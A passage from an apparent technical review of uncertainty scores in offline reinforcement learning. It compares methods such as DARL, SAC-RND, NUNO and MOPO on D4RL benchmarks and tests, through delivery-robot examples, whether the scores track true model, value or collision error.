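Adding a constant first feature makes this example compatible with a linear MDP, whose next-state probabilities must sum to 1. The logged pairs become (1, −1) and (1, 1), the query becomes (1, 0), and the feature-covariance score is 1 at the logged pairs and 0.71 at the query. In a linear model, the query's value is the average of the two logged values, and the average of two noisy measurements is more precise than one measurement. The low score at the query is therefore correct if the value is linear.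 If the value can dip between the two points, as it does on a pond between two safe paths, the neighbour distance is the better warning.

Taking the logarithm of the distance can also make the penalty invalid. A valid penalty must be at least as large as the size of the error, so it can't be negative, but the log distance is negative whenever the distance is below 1. Subtracting it then raises the value. The score also depends on the choice of units, since changing from metres to millimetres adds 6.9 for every feature dimension. DARL's clipping avoids these problems in practice, but the evidence for the method is its returns, not the linear theory.

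### DARL's scores on D4RL

On 15 datasets of running robots, DARL averaged 79.6, compared with 70.2 for CQL and 66.8 for TD3+BC, an agent that combines value learning with a term for copying the logged actions. DARL's advantage was largest on data from random policies and from mixtures of policies. On random Hopper data, it scored 32.3, and the best alternative in the comparison scored 8.3. The comparison omitted An and colleagues' ensembles of many critics, which average about 83 on the same 15 datasets. On medium Hopper data, their ensembles reached 100.3, while DARL scored 63.7.

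The results for the robotic hand are much weaker. The eight datasets came from human demonstrations or from policies that imitated them:

| Task | DARL, human data | CQL, human data | DARL, cloned data | CQL, cloned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twirling a pen | 70.4 | 55.8 | 41.6 | 40.3 |
| Hammering a nail | 3.2 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| Opening a door | 2.3 | 9.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Moving a ball | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

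DARL's whole advantage comes from the pen tasks. Six of its eight scores are below 4, so it hardly learned anything on those tasks. CQL averaged 3.4 on the same six, against DARL's 1.6, but never scored above 9.1, which suggests that the data are hard to learn from. A distance penalty can keep a policy close to 24-dimensional demonstrations, but it does not identify which of the demonstrated movements open the door.

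### Random network distillation as a penalty

Random network distillation (RND), described earlier as an exploration bonus, needs only two networks to score a state-action pair, whereas a neighbour search needs the whole dataset. A predictor learns to match the output of a fixed random network on the logged pairs, and its remaining error b(s, a) is the score.

Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, worked out where in the Bellman target such a score belongs. Subtracting it from the logged reward has almost no effect, because the logged action is familiar and its score is close to zero. The danger comes from the next action a′, which the policy chooses:

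target = r + γ [Q(s′, a′) − b(s′, a′)]

Suppose the robot's next choice is between the park path, with an estimate of 10 and a score of 0, and the pond, with an estimate of 13 and a score of 5. Penalizing the next action lowers the pond's estimate to 8, so the policy takes the path. If the penalty is applied to the logged reward instead, the policy chooses the pond because its estimate is still 13.

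Rezaeifar and colleagues tried RND as this score, but it performed poorly. On data from a simulated walking robot, the distribution of its scores for logged actions was almost the same as for random, shuffled and noisy actions. They concluded that RND does not discriminate well enough, perhaps because it was designed for images and discrete actions. They instead used the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, which separated the groups better. With this score, their agent averaged 50.3 on 12 running-robot datasets, compared with 52.3 for CQL, and 42.6 on 12 hand datasets, compared with 40.3 for CQL.

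Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, repeated the test on the same dataset and got the opposite result. RND clearly separated logged actions from altered ones, about as well as an ensemble of 25 trained critics. In the earlier team's published code, the predictor had two fewer layers than the random network. A predictor that is too small cannot copy its target even on logged data, so the error is high everywhere. Nikulin and colleagues could not confirm that this caused the earlier result, because the earlier paper did not list its final settings. They also found that a predictor larger than its target sometimes copied it correctly even on unfamiliar actions, which would make the error low everywhere.

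### Detecting an action is not enough

The score could now detect unfamiliar actions, but an agent that used it as a penalty still did worse than CQL. To find out why, Nikulin and colleagues removed the critics and trained a policy mainly to minimize the penalty. Since logged actions have the lowest penalty, the policy should have learned to copy them. Instead, the penalty on its actions stayed far too high, and the actions sometimes moved further from the logged ones.

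The policy learns by gradient descent, so the penalty also has to decrease towards the data. Suppose the logged steering angle is 0° and the penalty is 0 there, 0.9 at 10°, 0.8 at 20° and 0.9 at 30°. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 correctly flags all three unfamiliar angles, and the AUROC is perfect. But a policy that starts at 15° moves to 20°, farther from the logged angle, and stays there because the penalty rises in both directions.

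The remedy was to change how the random network combines state and action. The usual approach joins the two into one long input. Nikulin and colleagues instead used feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), in which the action passes through the network and the state rescales and shifts its hidden activations h:

h ← γ(s) · h + β(s)

The multiplication is element by element, and γ(s) is the output of a fixed layer with random weights, not the discount factor. With this change, the policy could reduce the penalty and copy the logged behaviour. Other multiplicative designs also worked. In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, the downhill directions had been noisy except very near the data, but with FiLM they pointed smoothly to the right place from everywhere. The researchers do not claim that this result holds for larger problems.

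The resulting agent, SAC-RND, averaged 85.2 over 18 running-robot datasets, the same as An and colleagues' diversified critics. On AntMaze it averaged 76.6, compared with 83.6 for the best ensemble. A million updates took 19.6 minutes with SAC-RND, 12.9 with the same base agent without the penalty, 20.5 with ten critics and 424 with 500. An and colleagues had found that 500 critics only doubled training time, but they used slower code, in which fixed overheads probably masked much of the added computation time. In either case, RND saves little time over a ten-critic ensemble of small networks.

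Its performance depends on the penalty weight, which Nikulin and colleagues chose for each dataset by running trained policies in the simulator. The best weights ranged from 0.1 to 25 across the running robots. They estimate that satisfactory results require trying at least five policies in the real environment. For the delivery robot, that would mean at least five test drives, each with a different untested policy.

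### NUNO: learning a distance inside a dynamics model

DARL and SAC-RND penalize values directly. Koprulu, Djeumou and Topcu (2025), in *Neural Stochastic Differential Equations for Uncertainty-Aware, Offline RL*, built a distance score into a dynamics model instead. Their method, NUNO, describes motion as a stochastic differential equation:

ds = f(s, a) dt + [σ(s, a) + h(η(s, a))] dW

The drift f is the predicted rate of change, and dW is random noise. The term σ scales the noise to match the randomness in the data. The term η is meant to grow with distance from the data, and h turns it into extra noise up to a fixed maximum. A single model therefore has separate terms for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

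The simplest way to learn η is to train it to predict the distance from a random point to a random logged pair, which gives the average distance from a point to the data. Koprulu and colleagues proved that this function is convex and that moving downhill on it leads towards the region the data enclose. But a convex function can never be higher midway between two points than the average of its values at them, so if the log holds two clusters, the score cannot identify the gap between them as far from the data.

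NUNO therefore shapes η with local conditions. At each logged pair z, the loss pushes η and its gradient towards zero. Within a small radius of z, set to 0.1, it also asks for strong convexity:

η(z₂) ≥ η(z₁) + ∇η(z₁) · (z₂ − z₁) + μ‖z₂ − z₁‖²

If the score η and its gradient are zero at a logged pair, η must be at least 0.01μ at a distance of 0.1 from that pair. A second network learns μ for each pair, and another loss term, the sum of 1/μ, favors large values of μ. The score therefore rises with distance from the data, forming a separate bowl around each cluster.

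These conditions conflict where the data are dense. If two logged pairs lie 0.05 apart, both should have a score of zero, but strong convexity around the first requires a score of at least 0.0025μ at the second, so training can only find a compromise. The conditions also apply only near the data, so the score farther away depends on how the network extrapolates. On three two-dimensional examples it extrapolated well, with clear boundaries around the clusters. The convexity proof covers the simple average distance, not this trained version, which Koprulu and colleagues leave to future work to analyze formally.

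The agent trains partly on trips that the model simulates. NUNO subtracts a multiple of η from each simulated reward, as MOPO does with ensemble uncertainty, and ends a trip early when the sum of η along it exceeds a threshold. If η is 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 over four steps and the threshold is 1, the trip ends at the fourth step. The threshold is computed from the logged data. For example, it may be the average of the highest 10% of sums over all logged sequences of the same length, so that at most 10% of those sequences exceed it. This rule works like a gate on a robot, except that a false alarm shortens a simulated trip instead of making the robot brake.

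### Where NUNO's gains come from

NUNO averaged 83.8 over 12 D4RL datasets, and the next-best method in the comparison, an ensemble method called MOBILE, averaged 80.0. NUNO's entire lead comes from the three datasets collected with random policies. On the random Hopper dataset, NUNO scored 73.2 and no other method exceeded 38.1. On the nine non-random datasets, MOBILE averaged 96.7 and NUNO averaged 94.7.

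But on the random datasets NUNO's penalty weight was only 0.001, and Koprulu and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty was practically off. The threshold for cutting rollouts short was also at or near its most permissive setting. A better dynamics model is the more likely explanation. Its drift term has some physics built in, such as velocity being the rate of change of position, and the model's long-range predictions were usually far more accurate than an ensemble's.

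An ablation gives better evidence for the distance score. The researchers kept the model and the agent but replaced η with σ, the estimate of ordinary randomness:

| Dataset | Penalty from distance (η) | Penalty from randomness (σ) |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | 52.7 | 50.6 |
| Hopper, random | 73.2 | 71.7 |
| Walker2d, random | 27.7 | 18.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 97.0 | 10.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.2 | 112.6 |
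| Walker2d, medium-expert | 113.2 | 48.3 |

On the medium-expert data, where the penalty weight was 1, the choice of score made a very large difference for two of the three robots. However, σ is a weak baseline because it does not measure a lack of data, so the result does not show that η would outperform ensemble disagreement in the same agent.

NUNO also led on NeoRL, a benchmark with more cautiously collected data, scoring 70.6 to MOBILE's 60.7 over nine datasets. More than half of that lead came from one Hopper dataset. On both benchmarks, the researchers averaged the best score each run reached during training. Without a simulator, an operator could not tell when a run had reached its best score.

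### Counts, grids and slim ensembles

RND's error shrinks as training continues, so it does not reliably reflect how often a pair occurs in the log. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, train one predictor on several fixed random networks, with a random choice of target each time. After n occurrences of a pair, the best prediction f is the average of n random draws. If the targets have mean m and mean square B, then f² is on average m² + (B − m²)/n, so

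(f² − m²)/(B − m²)

averages 1/n. With targets of +1 and −1 this is the coin-flip count, and with a single target the method reduces to ordinary RND. Individual estimates are very noisy for rare pairs. With targets of 1 and 3, one occurrence gives an estimate of either −3 or 5, whose average is the correct value of 1. The method therefore adds the squared distance between f and m, which works better for rare pairs. For an action with no occurrences at all, both terms still depend on how the predictor extrapolates.

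Grid-mapping pseudo-counts use no neural network. The method divides each state and action variable into intervals and counts the logged pairs in each cell. It is simple, and training cannot make the counts collapse, but it is practical only with few dimensions. Hopper has 11 state variables and 3 action variables, so five intervals per variable give about 6.1 billion cells, of which a log of a million pairs can occupy at most about one in 6,000. Wider intervals fill a larger share of the cells but treat more distinct actions as identical. Two nearly equal actions on either side of a boundary can also have very different counts.

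Some competing methods keep the ensemble but make it smaller by sharing most of its weights. In *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024) give all critics one shared weight matrix, which each critic adapts with two vectors of its own. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, ten separate critics need 655,360 weights, while the shared design needs 70,656. The agent then uses the lowest of the critics' estimates. Nguyen and colleagues report performance on D4RL matching the best methods. Such savings warrant caution because, according to Nikulin and colleagues, Ghasemipour and colleagues found in 2022 that popular efficient ensembles did not match full ones in offline learning.

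*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) uses a small ensemble of value estimates to adjust how cautious the learner is in each state. It builds on IQL, which learns only from logged actions and is equally cautious in every state. UNIQ divides the ensemble's disagreement by a high percentile of the Bellman errors on held-out data, a technique from conformal prediction. That technique's guarantee applies to the Bellman errors, and Upadhyay describes the division as a global rescaling, not a guarantee for any single state. UNIQ averaged 85.2 over nine datasets, compared with 81.6 for IQL and 92.9 for An and colleagues' diversified critics. It used about a tenth of the memory estimated for the diversified critics.

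An ablation on four datasets makes it doubtful that the disagreement caused the gain. The full method averaged 59.4, while a version with a one-member ensemble, which has zero disagreement everywhere, averaged 59.1. Both figures come from one random seed and are hard to reconcile with the main results. On one Hopper dataset, the full method scored 59.3 with that seed in the ablation but averaged 101.6 over three seeds, including the same one, in the main comparison. If both tables used the same scoring rule, the other two seeds would have to average about 123.

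### Which part of the agent earned the return

DARL combines its distance score with several critics and a cloning term, and each of these restrains the policy without the score. The policy maximizes

v · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the logged action and v balances the two terms. The second term is itself a squared distance from the data. Zhang and colleagues did test a version that kept the critics and the cloning term but did not adapt the truncation to distance. It already reached expert level on the six datasets with expert data. The adaptive truncation helped on most of the others, but comparing it with no adaptation does not show whether another score, such as the critics' own disagreement, would have done as well.

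ReBRAC, a carefully tuned relative of TD3+BC with two critics, has no score for unfamiliar inputs at all. The averages below cover the 15 running-robot datasets that all the agents share, with results from Zhang and colleagues, Nikulin and colleagues and Yang and colleagues:

| Agent | Uncertainty score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | none | 66.8 |
| CQL | none | 70.2 |
| ReBRAC | none | 78.0 |
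| DARL | neighbour distance | 79.6 |
| SAC-RND, ten seeds | RND error | 79.4 |
| SAC-RND, original four seeds | RND error | 82.3 |
| Diversified critics | ensemble disagreement | 82.9 |
| RND with several targets | RND error and count | 83.1 |

Better tuning, without any uncertainty score, raised the average by 11 points over TD3+BC. ReBRAC and DARL differ by less than 2 points, while two sets of SAC-RND runs differ by almost 3. The order reverses on AntMaze, where ReBRAC averaged 76.8 and SAC-RND averaged 60.9 in the ten-seed results, possibly on a different version of the datasets.

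The fairest comparisons change only the score. NUNO's ablation does this, and distance did better, though the alternative was poor. Dadashi and colleagues did the same when they compared a learned distance with a Euclidean one, and the choice hardly mattered. A stricter control would keep the sizes of the penalties but assign them to actions at random, to test whether the agent benefits from penalizing the right actions or just from more pessimism.

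Even a fair comparison of returns would not show whether a gate is reliable. A successful penalty keeps the policy near the data, so the simulator seldom tests the uncertainty score far from it. An agent could earn a return of 100 with an uncertainty score that is accurate for small changes in steering but meaningless on ice, as long as its policy never reaches the ice. A gate has to work when something other than the policy, such as a diversion or a broken wheel, takes the robot far from the data.

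## Direct measurement: do the scores track true error?

The most direct way to judge a score is to compare it with the true error at many states. Measuring the true error takes a simulator or repeated trials, and some researchers instead assume that the score tracks it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), for example, adjusts an agent's choices where an ensemble of value networks or a group of human annotators disagrees. The method assumes that some function of this uncertainty bounds the error in the reward. That assumption could fail in the cycle lane example. If every annotator overlooks the cyclists and the log holds thousands of trips along the lane, both kinds of disagreement are small even though the reward is wrong.

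### Noise and perturbed environments

*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) tested each of four uncertainty scores for a DQN on three small simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). One score came from an ensemble of 80 networks, and another from dropout, with 80 random passes through one network. The other two, a deep kernel and a feature-density score called PostNet, were single-model scores that need only one pass.

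PostNet fits a probability density to the network's features for each action and converts the density at a query into a number of imaginary observations, n. It then averages the network's prediction, with weight n/(n + 1), and a very vague prior. The network's weight is 99% at n = 99 but only about 1% at n = 0.01, where the result is almost as vague as the prior.

In one test, the researchers replaced every state with random noise. Measured by AUROC, the deep kernel and PostNet separated noise from ordinary states very well, while the ensemble and dropout did poorly. On CartPole, increasing the ensemble from 10 networks to 80 made little difference.

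Pure noise is easy to detect, however. A CartPole episode ends when the pole leans more than 15 degrees, or 0.26 radians. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, so about 79% of the noise states have a larger angle. A simple limit on the angle would catch these states without any uncertainty score.

The result agrees with a theorem in the same paper. As a state is scaled up without bound, the features of a standard network eventually move away in a straight line, under a mild condition on its weights. Their kernel similarity to every reference point then falls to zero, and the variance returns to its prior level. PostNet has a similar guarantee. Both guarantees hold only in this limit, so they don't cover unfamiliar states that lie between familiar ones, such as a frozen pond between two familiar paths.

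Charpentier and colleagues also checked whether uncertainty fell as the agent trained for longer in the same environment. Only PostNet's uncertainty fell, while the other models' rose or failed to settle. This included the deep kernel model, although it detected noise well. A score can therefore rank unfamiliar states as more uncertain than familiar ones while its overall level drifts. An engineer who set a gate's threshold using an early version of such an agent would have to reset it for every later version.

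The last test perturbed the states, the actions or the physics with increasing strength. The deep kernel and PostNet consistently became more uncertain when the states were perturbed. Perturbed actions were the hardest to detect, and none of the four methods has a guarantee for them. In CartPole, this perturbation changed the force on the cart. The score depends on the state and the action the agent chose. If the motor delivers half the intended force, neither changes at that moment, so only the later states can look unusual.

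Like DARL's test with noisy actions, these experiments measure novelty. Stronger perturbations of states and actions lowered every agent's reward. In recorded LunarLander flights with strong perturbations, PostNet's uncertainty rose as the spacecraft neared the ground before a crash. But a lower average reward in a perturbed environment doesn't show that the uncertainty score is high at the states where the value estimate is wrong.

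### Ensemble penalties against simulator error

*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) compared uncertainty penalties with actual model error. All the penalties came from ensembles of dynamics models, so the study is not direct evidence about single-model scores, but it is an example of careful measurement.

The researchers first trained models on one D4RL dataset and tested them on other datasets from the same robot. At each recorded state and action, they compared the penalty with the squared difference between the predicted and recorded next states.

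The second test was closer to what happens in offline learning. They trained policies inside the learned model without any penalty, then kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most. These policies had learned to exploit the model's errors. (The next section explains why policies seek out such errors.) The researchers generated trajectories in the model, loaded each state and action into the real simulator and recorded where the robot would actually have gone. The table gives the rank correlation between penalty and error:

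| Ensemble penalty | HalfCheetah, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between two members | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest noise level any member predicts (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

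On HalfCheetah, the rank correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.61. If scores and errors follow a joint bell curve after suitable rescaling, the state with the higher score also has the larger error in about 72% of pairs, down from about 81%, where guessing would give 50%. So the penalty became less accurate on the states that were most important to catch. Hopper showed no similar drop, so a result from one robot may not carry over to another, even within the same benchmark.

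The penalty in the last row came from a method for learning from images, and it hardly tracked model error on HalfCheetah. A plausible formula can therefore be a poor measure of error. Adding more models to the ensemble did not reliably fix a weak penalty, since it improved the correlation in some settings and reduced it in others.

Ranking errors accurately also did not guarantee a high return. Lu and colleagues let an automatic search choose the penalty, its weight and other settings for each of 12 datasets. For three of them, it chose MOPO's penalty, which ranked errors less accurately than the ensemble's standard deviation. The ensemble's variance and standard deviation put states in nearly the same order, but the variance never performed well on Hopper, while it brought large gains on HalfCheetah. Squaring the standard deviation makes its high values much larger relative to its low ones,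 which changes how the penalty affects the policy.

### Distance from the data or model error?

Lu and colleagues also tested how well the penalty detected the largest errors along the simulated trajectories, and how well it detected the state-action pairs farthest from the data, measured by Euclidean distance to the nearest logged neighbour. If the penalty were mainly a measure of distance, it should have been better at detecting the distant pairs than the large errors.

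Besides AUROC, they reported average precision. To compute it, one lowers the alarm threshold step by step. Each time another true event triggers an alarm, one notes what share of the alarms so far were correct, and finally one averages these shares. The results for the ensemble's standard deviation, averaged over both robots, were:

| Events | AUROC, model error | Average precision, model error | AUROC, distance | Average precision, distance |
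|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest 10% | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Largest 5% | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| Largest 1% | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

The penalty followed model error more closely than it followed distance from the data, especially in the first row. Some states far from the data had low uncertainty. Lu and colleagues also found that the model's error rose in sudden spikes rather than simply growing as a trajectory drifted away from the data, and that the trajectory could return to valid states after a spike.

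The paper offers two explanations for the low uncertainty at distant states. The model may have generalized correctly to some of them, in which case low uncertainty was right. Feature collapse may also have mapped distant states onto familiar ones, in which case low uncertainty was right only where the model happened to be accurate. The figures don't show how much each contributed.

The first explanation is a problem for distance-aware scores. A perfect measure of distance would reach an AUROC of 1 in the distance column, but it would also flag every distant state that the model predicts correctly. A gate using it would raise false alarms at those states, and a penalty would keep the policy away from them. Lu and colleagues suspect that training on such states is part of why model-based methods succeed. However, their distance measure gave every joint angle and speed equal weight in its original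 units, and a better one might have followed model error more closely.

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* compares a bootstrapped ensemble of ten networks with the random-function score that DEVOTE uses, on eight standard regression datasets. The researchers sorted each dataset along one input and removed the middle third before training. The DEVOTE score is distance-aware but not strictly single-model, because it combines several random functions. In these experiments it learned from the training inputs but not their labels.

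AUROC here measures how well a score separates familiar points from unfamiliar points with large errors. The linear correlation covers all test points, including unfamiliar ones with small errors. For the standard datasets, the researchers measured error against a network trained on all the data.

| Data | AUROC, distance-aware | AUROC, ensemble | Correlation with error, distance-aware | Correlation with error, ensemble |
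|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight datasets | 0.844 | 0.734 | 0.176 | 0.304 |
| Power | 0.907 | 0.557 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| Energy | 0.847 | 0.896 | 0.068 | 0.487 |
| Synthetic functions | 0.997 | 0.931 | 0.596 | 0.410 |

On average, the distance-aware score was better at finding unfamiliar points with large errors but worse at predicting the size of errors overall. On the Power dataset, it found most of the unfamiliar points that the network predicted badly, but its correlation with error was almost zero. A likely reason is that it gave equally high scores to unfamiliar points that the network predicted well.

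The synthetic functions came from a Gaussian process whose values become less correlated as inputs move apart. The distance-aware score tracked error better than the ensemble did on these functions. Distance is a good guide to error if the predicted quantity varies with that distance, which may not be true of real data.

### A high correlation that misses the worst errors

Missing one patch of black ice barely changes a rank correlation, as the background section noted, and missing ten hardly lowers it. Suppose the delivery robot's dynamics model is tested at 1,000 states. At 990 of them, the error is between 1 and 10 centimetres and the score ranks the errors perfectly. The other ten are patches of black ice, where the error is 2 metres. They look like familiar ground in the camera images, so they get the ten lowest scores.

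The rank correlation is

1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a state's rank by error and its rank by score, and n is the number of states. Each ordinary state moves up ten places in the order by score, because the ice patches sit below it. This adds 990 × 10² = 99,000 to the sum. Each ice patch is 990 places too low, which adds 10 × 990² = 9,801,000. The total is 9,900,000, and the correlation is 1 − 0.059 = 0.94.

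That correlation is higher than any in Lu and colleagues' comparison, but the AUROC for detecting the ten worst errors is 0, the lowest possible value. A gate based on this score could not catch any patch of ice without also stopping the robot at every other state.

Lu and colleagues' measurements show a milder version of this problem. For detecting the largest 1% of errors, the penalty's AUROC was 0.93, but its average precision was only 0.25. Suppose a robot takes 10,000 steps, 100 of which have errors this large, and the scores for steps with and without such errors follow bell curves of equal width. A gate with a 1% false-alarm rate would then catch about 41 of the 100 and raise 99 false alarms. Catching 90 would raise about 2,100 false alarms. Random scores would have an average precision of about 0.01, so the penalty was very informative about rare errors, but it was still far from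 precise enough to stop a robot at every alarm.

Reporting the error rate among the states that a gate lets through would reveal both problems. In the ice example, a gate that stops the robot at the 10% of states with the highest scores lets through the other 900, including all ten with severe errors. The share of severe errors therefore rises from 1% to 1.1%.

### Value error: few direct measurements

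Value error is harder to measure than model error because estimating the true return takes many complete runs from each state. Few studies directly compare single-model scores with value error, even in work from 2025 and 2026. The closest comparison is again in the study that introduced DEVOTE. DEVOTE's value network takes an extra input that selects one of several random functions, so the method falls between a single model and an ensemble.

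The researchers froze a partly trained policy to keep the true values fixed, then trained only the value networks for two million steps, on a simulated cart and pole and on a running robot. For each task, they chose six starting configurations, from common ones to extreme ones such as a cart racing along the rail, and varied one speed over 20 values in each. At each of these 120 states per task, they compared the predicted value with the average return of 16 runs.

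Training the mean value and the uncertainty separately, which helped on the cart and pole, helped on the running robot only when the length scale was at least 2.5. Both separate and standard training predicted values badly in parts of the unfamiliar region. On the cart and pole, standard training produced fairly uniform uncertainty across familiar and unfamiliar states, while separate training produced higher uncertainty where data were sparse.

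This is useful evidence, but the number of states is small, and the researchers deliberately included very rare ones. A score can correlate with error in such a sample just by separating common states from extreme ones, but a gate has to make finer distinctions near its threshold. The paper does not use the scores to decide when to stop or to change the policy.

UVU is a single-model score for uncertainty about long-run value, but Zanger and colleagues judged it by the decisions it produced rather than by its correlation with value error. In the earlier grid-world benchmark, the agent had to go to a door of a given colour. The policy that collected the data was expert at most tasks but systematically failed at some, such as opening any door on the north wall. Before starting, the agent could reject some colours, and it was then given one of the remaining tasks. A good score should make it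 reject the tasks for which its learned policy would take it outside the collected data.

On the largest grids, the average return was 6.72 with UVU and 6.53 with an ensemble of 35 value networks. Rejecting tasks at random gave 3.39. RND, a single-model score that covers only one-step novelty, gave 2.25 and did worse than random rejection at every grid size. Nearly every task appeared somewhere in the data, so one-step novelty carried little information about which ones the agent could complete. That would explain why RND did no better than random rejection, but not why it did worse.

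A version of RND that also accounted for later uncertainty reached 5.64. The comparison suggests that what a score estimates can matter more than whether it comes from one model or many, but it doesn't show how large the value errors were.

### When uncertainty says little about collisions

Harm is one step further removed from the data than value error. Wang (2026) measured it directly, as collisions, in *Learning from World Feedback*. A simulated robot crossed a 10-metre-square arena with eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones. Its 32 noisy lidar beams, with a range of 5 metres, measured distances but not the obstacles' velocities, so the setting was partially observable, meaning that the sensors did not reveal everything that determined what happened next.

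At each step, a planner compared 50 sequences of ten actions. It chose the one with the lowest cost, which consisted mainly of the predicted distance to the goal and λ times a risk term. The uncertainty penalty used the disagreement of three dynamics models, or dropout when there was only one model. Neither is a distance-aware score. Each figure below comes from 200 episodes:

| Risk term | Collisions at λ = 0 | Collisions at λ = 1 | Collisions at λ = 5 | AUROC for collision |
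|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 26% | 30% | 34% | 0.60 |
| Learned collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% | 0.97 |
| Smallest lidar distance | 26% | 4% | 1% | 1.00 |

The penalty meant to make the robot safer was associated with more collisions. Across about 50,000 states, uncertainty had a weak positive correlation (0.108) with closeness to an obstacle. The correlation was 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. Wang's explanation is that a moving obstacle becomes predictable once the robot has observed it, so the models agree about it. Wang describes uncertainty as anti-correlated with safety risk, which is a stronger claim than these measurements support.

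An uncertainty penalty can lead a planner to choose a more dangerous route even when the overall correlation is positive, because the planner compares particular routes. Suppose one route crosses an empty but poorly modelled square, with an uncertainty of 0.6 and a 1% risk of collision. Another passes close to a pedestrian whom the robot has tracked for several seconds, with an uncertainty of 0.3 and a 5% risk. If the routes are otherwise equal, a planner with any uncertainty penalty will choose the second.

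The data make it unlikely that the penalty greatly reduced collisions, but they are weaker evidence that it increased them. In 200 episodes, 26% and 34% correspond to 52 and 68 collisions. If the two sets of episodes were independent, the difference of 8 percentage points would have a standard error of about 4.6, so chance could account for it. Wang used the same starting conditions in both sets, which could make a test more sensitive, but the reported significance test is for a different comparison, between the uncertainty penalty and the learned collision predictor. In a separate comparison with no risk term, the collision rate ranged from 12% to 38%, depending on the dynamics model.

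The alternatives used information that model uncertainty does not include. The lidar term measures closeness to obstacles, which almost defines a collision, so its AUROC of 1.00 is unsurprising. The learned predictor was a small network trained on about 50,000 state-action pairs, labelled by whether the next step ended in a collision. To train such a predictor, a delivery company would need records of crashes or realistic simulations of them.

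Wang limits the finding to partially observable settings where costs change abruptly, such as at the edge of an obstacle. Wang notes that uncertainty penalties give more sensible results in fully observable tasks with smooth dynamics. Lu and colleagues tested robots in conditions closer to these, but they measured prediction error, not physical harm.

Wang proposes testing any risk signal against recorded outcomes before using it, and rejecting it if its correlation is below 0.3 or its AUROC is below 0.65. Model uncertainty missed both thresholds here. Passing such a test would not be enough for a gate, since the score in the black-ice example has a correlation of 0.94 with error. There is also little reason to expect that a distance-aware score would have done better in this arena. If the training data contain many encounters with moving obstacles, another close encounter is near the data,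 so its score will be low just before a collision.

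## Stress under optimization: policies that find what the penalty misses

The measurements in the last section mostly covered states researchers had selected. Training a policy against a penalty is a harder test, because training favours whatever looks best after the penalty, including actions whose danger the score underestimates. The HalfCheetah measurements in that section hinted at this, since the ensemble penalty tracked model error less closely on policies that exploited the model.

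### MOPO's lower bound

The offline method MOPO, which penalizes rewards step by step, comes with a proof that such a penalty can be safe. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, compared a policy's return in a learned dynamics model, η̂(π), with its return in reality, η(π). Let V be the real value of following π, and let

G(s, a) = average V(s′) under the model − average V(s′) in reality

Suppose the policy runs in the model for j steps and in reality from then on. Running one more step in the model changes the expected return by γʲ⁺¹ times the average of G at the state and action reached after j steps. Adding up these changes turns a fully real trip into a fully simulated one:

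η̂(π) − η(π) = E_model[ γG₀ + γ²G₁ + γ³G₂ + … ]

Gₜ is the value of G at step t of the simulated trip. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, V lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so |G| is at most D/(1 − γ). D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability under the model and its probability in reality.

Now suppose that a score u(s, a) is at least as large as D at every state and action. Yu and colleagues call such a score admissible. Subtracting λu from every reward, with λ = γ/(1 − γ), removes at least as much return as the model's errors can add. The penalized return in the model is therefore never higher than the real return, whatever the policy. It also follows that the policy π̂ with the highest penalized return satisfies

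η(π̂) ≥ η(π) − 2λ · E_model[ u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + … ] for every policy π

so π̂ does nearly as well as any policy that stays where the score is low.

This λ is very conservative. At γ = 0.99 it equals 99, so a model that misplaces 1% of the probability incurs a penalty of 0.99 per step, almost the largest possible reward. In practice, Yu and colleagues tune λ and use the largest noise level predicted by any ensemble member as the score. They acknowledge that this score has no theoretical guarantee.

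### One blind spot is enough

The sum in the proof runs over the states that the policy visits in the model, so the policy determines which errors count. Suppose the park path has a return of 10. The model predicts that the robot will cross the frozen pond smoothly, with a return of 13, but in reality the robot falls through and the return is −20. To cover this error, the penalty along the pond route would have to total at least 33. If the score there is zero, the policy chooses the pond route, even if the score is correct everywhere else.

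Searching over many plans makes such errors likely to matter. Suppose 1,000 plans have the same true return, and their estimated returns, even after the penalty, have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate then exceeds the true return by about 3.2 on average. With a million plans, the excess is about 4.9.

A few plans with understated uncertainty can dominate this search. Suppose the errors of ten of the 1,000 plans have a standard deviation of 5, but the score is 1 for every plan. The planner then picks one of those ten about 95% of the time, and the average excess rises to about 7.7. If the score equaled the correct standard deviation for each plan and the planner subtracted twice the score from each estimate, it would pick one of the ten only about 12% of the time. These figures illustrate the effect but do not predict its size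 in a real system, because policy training does not compare independent plans one by one.

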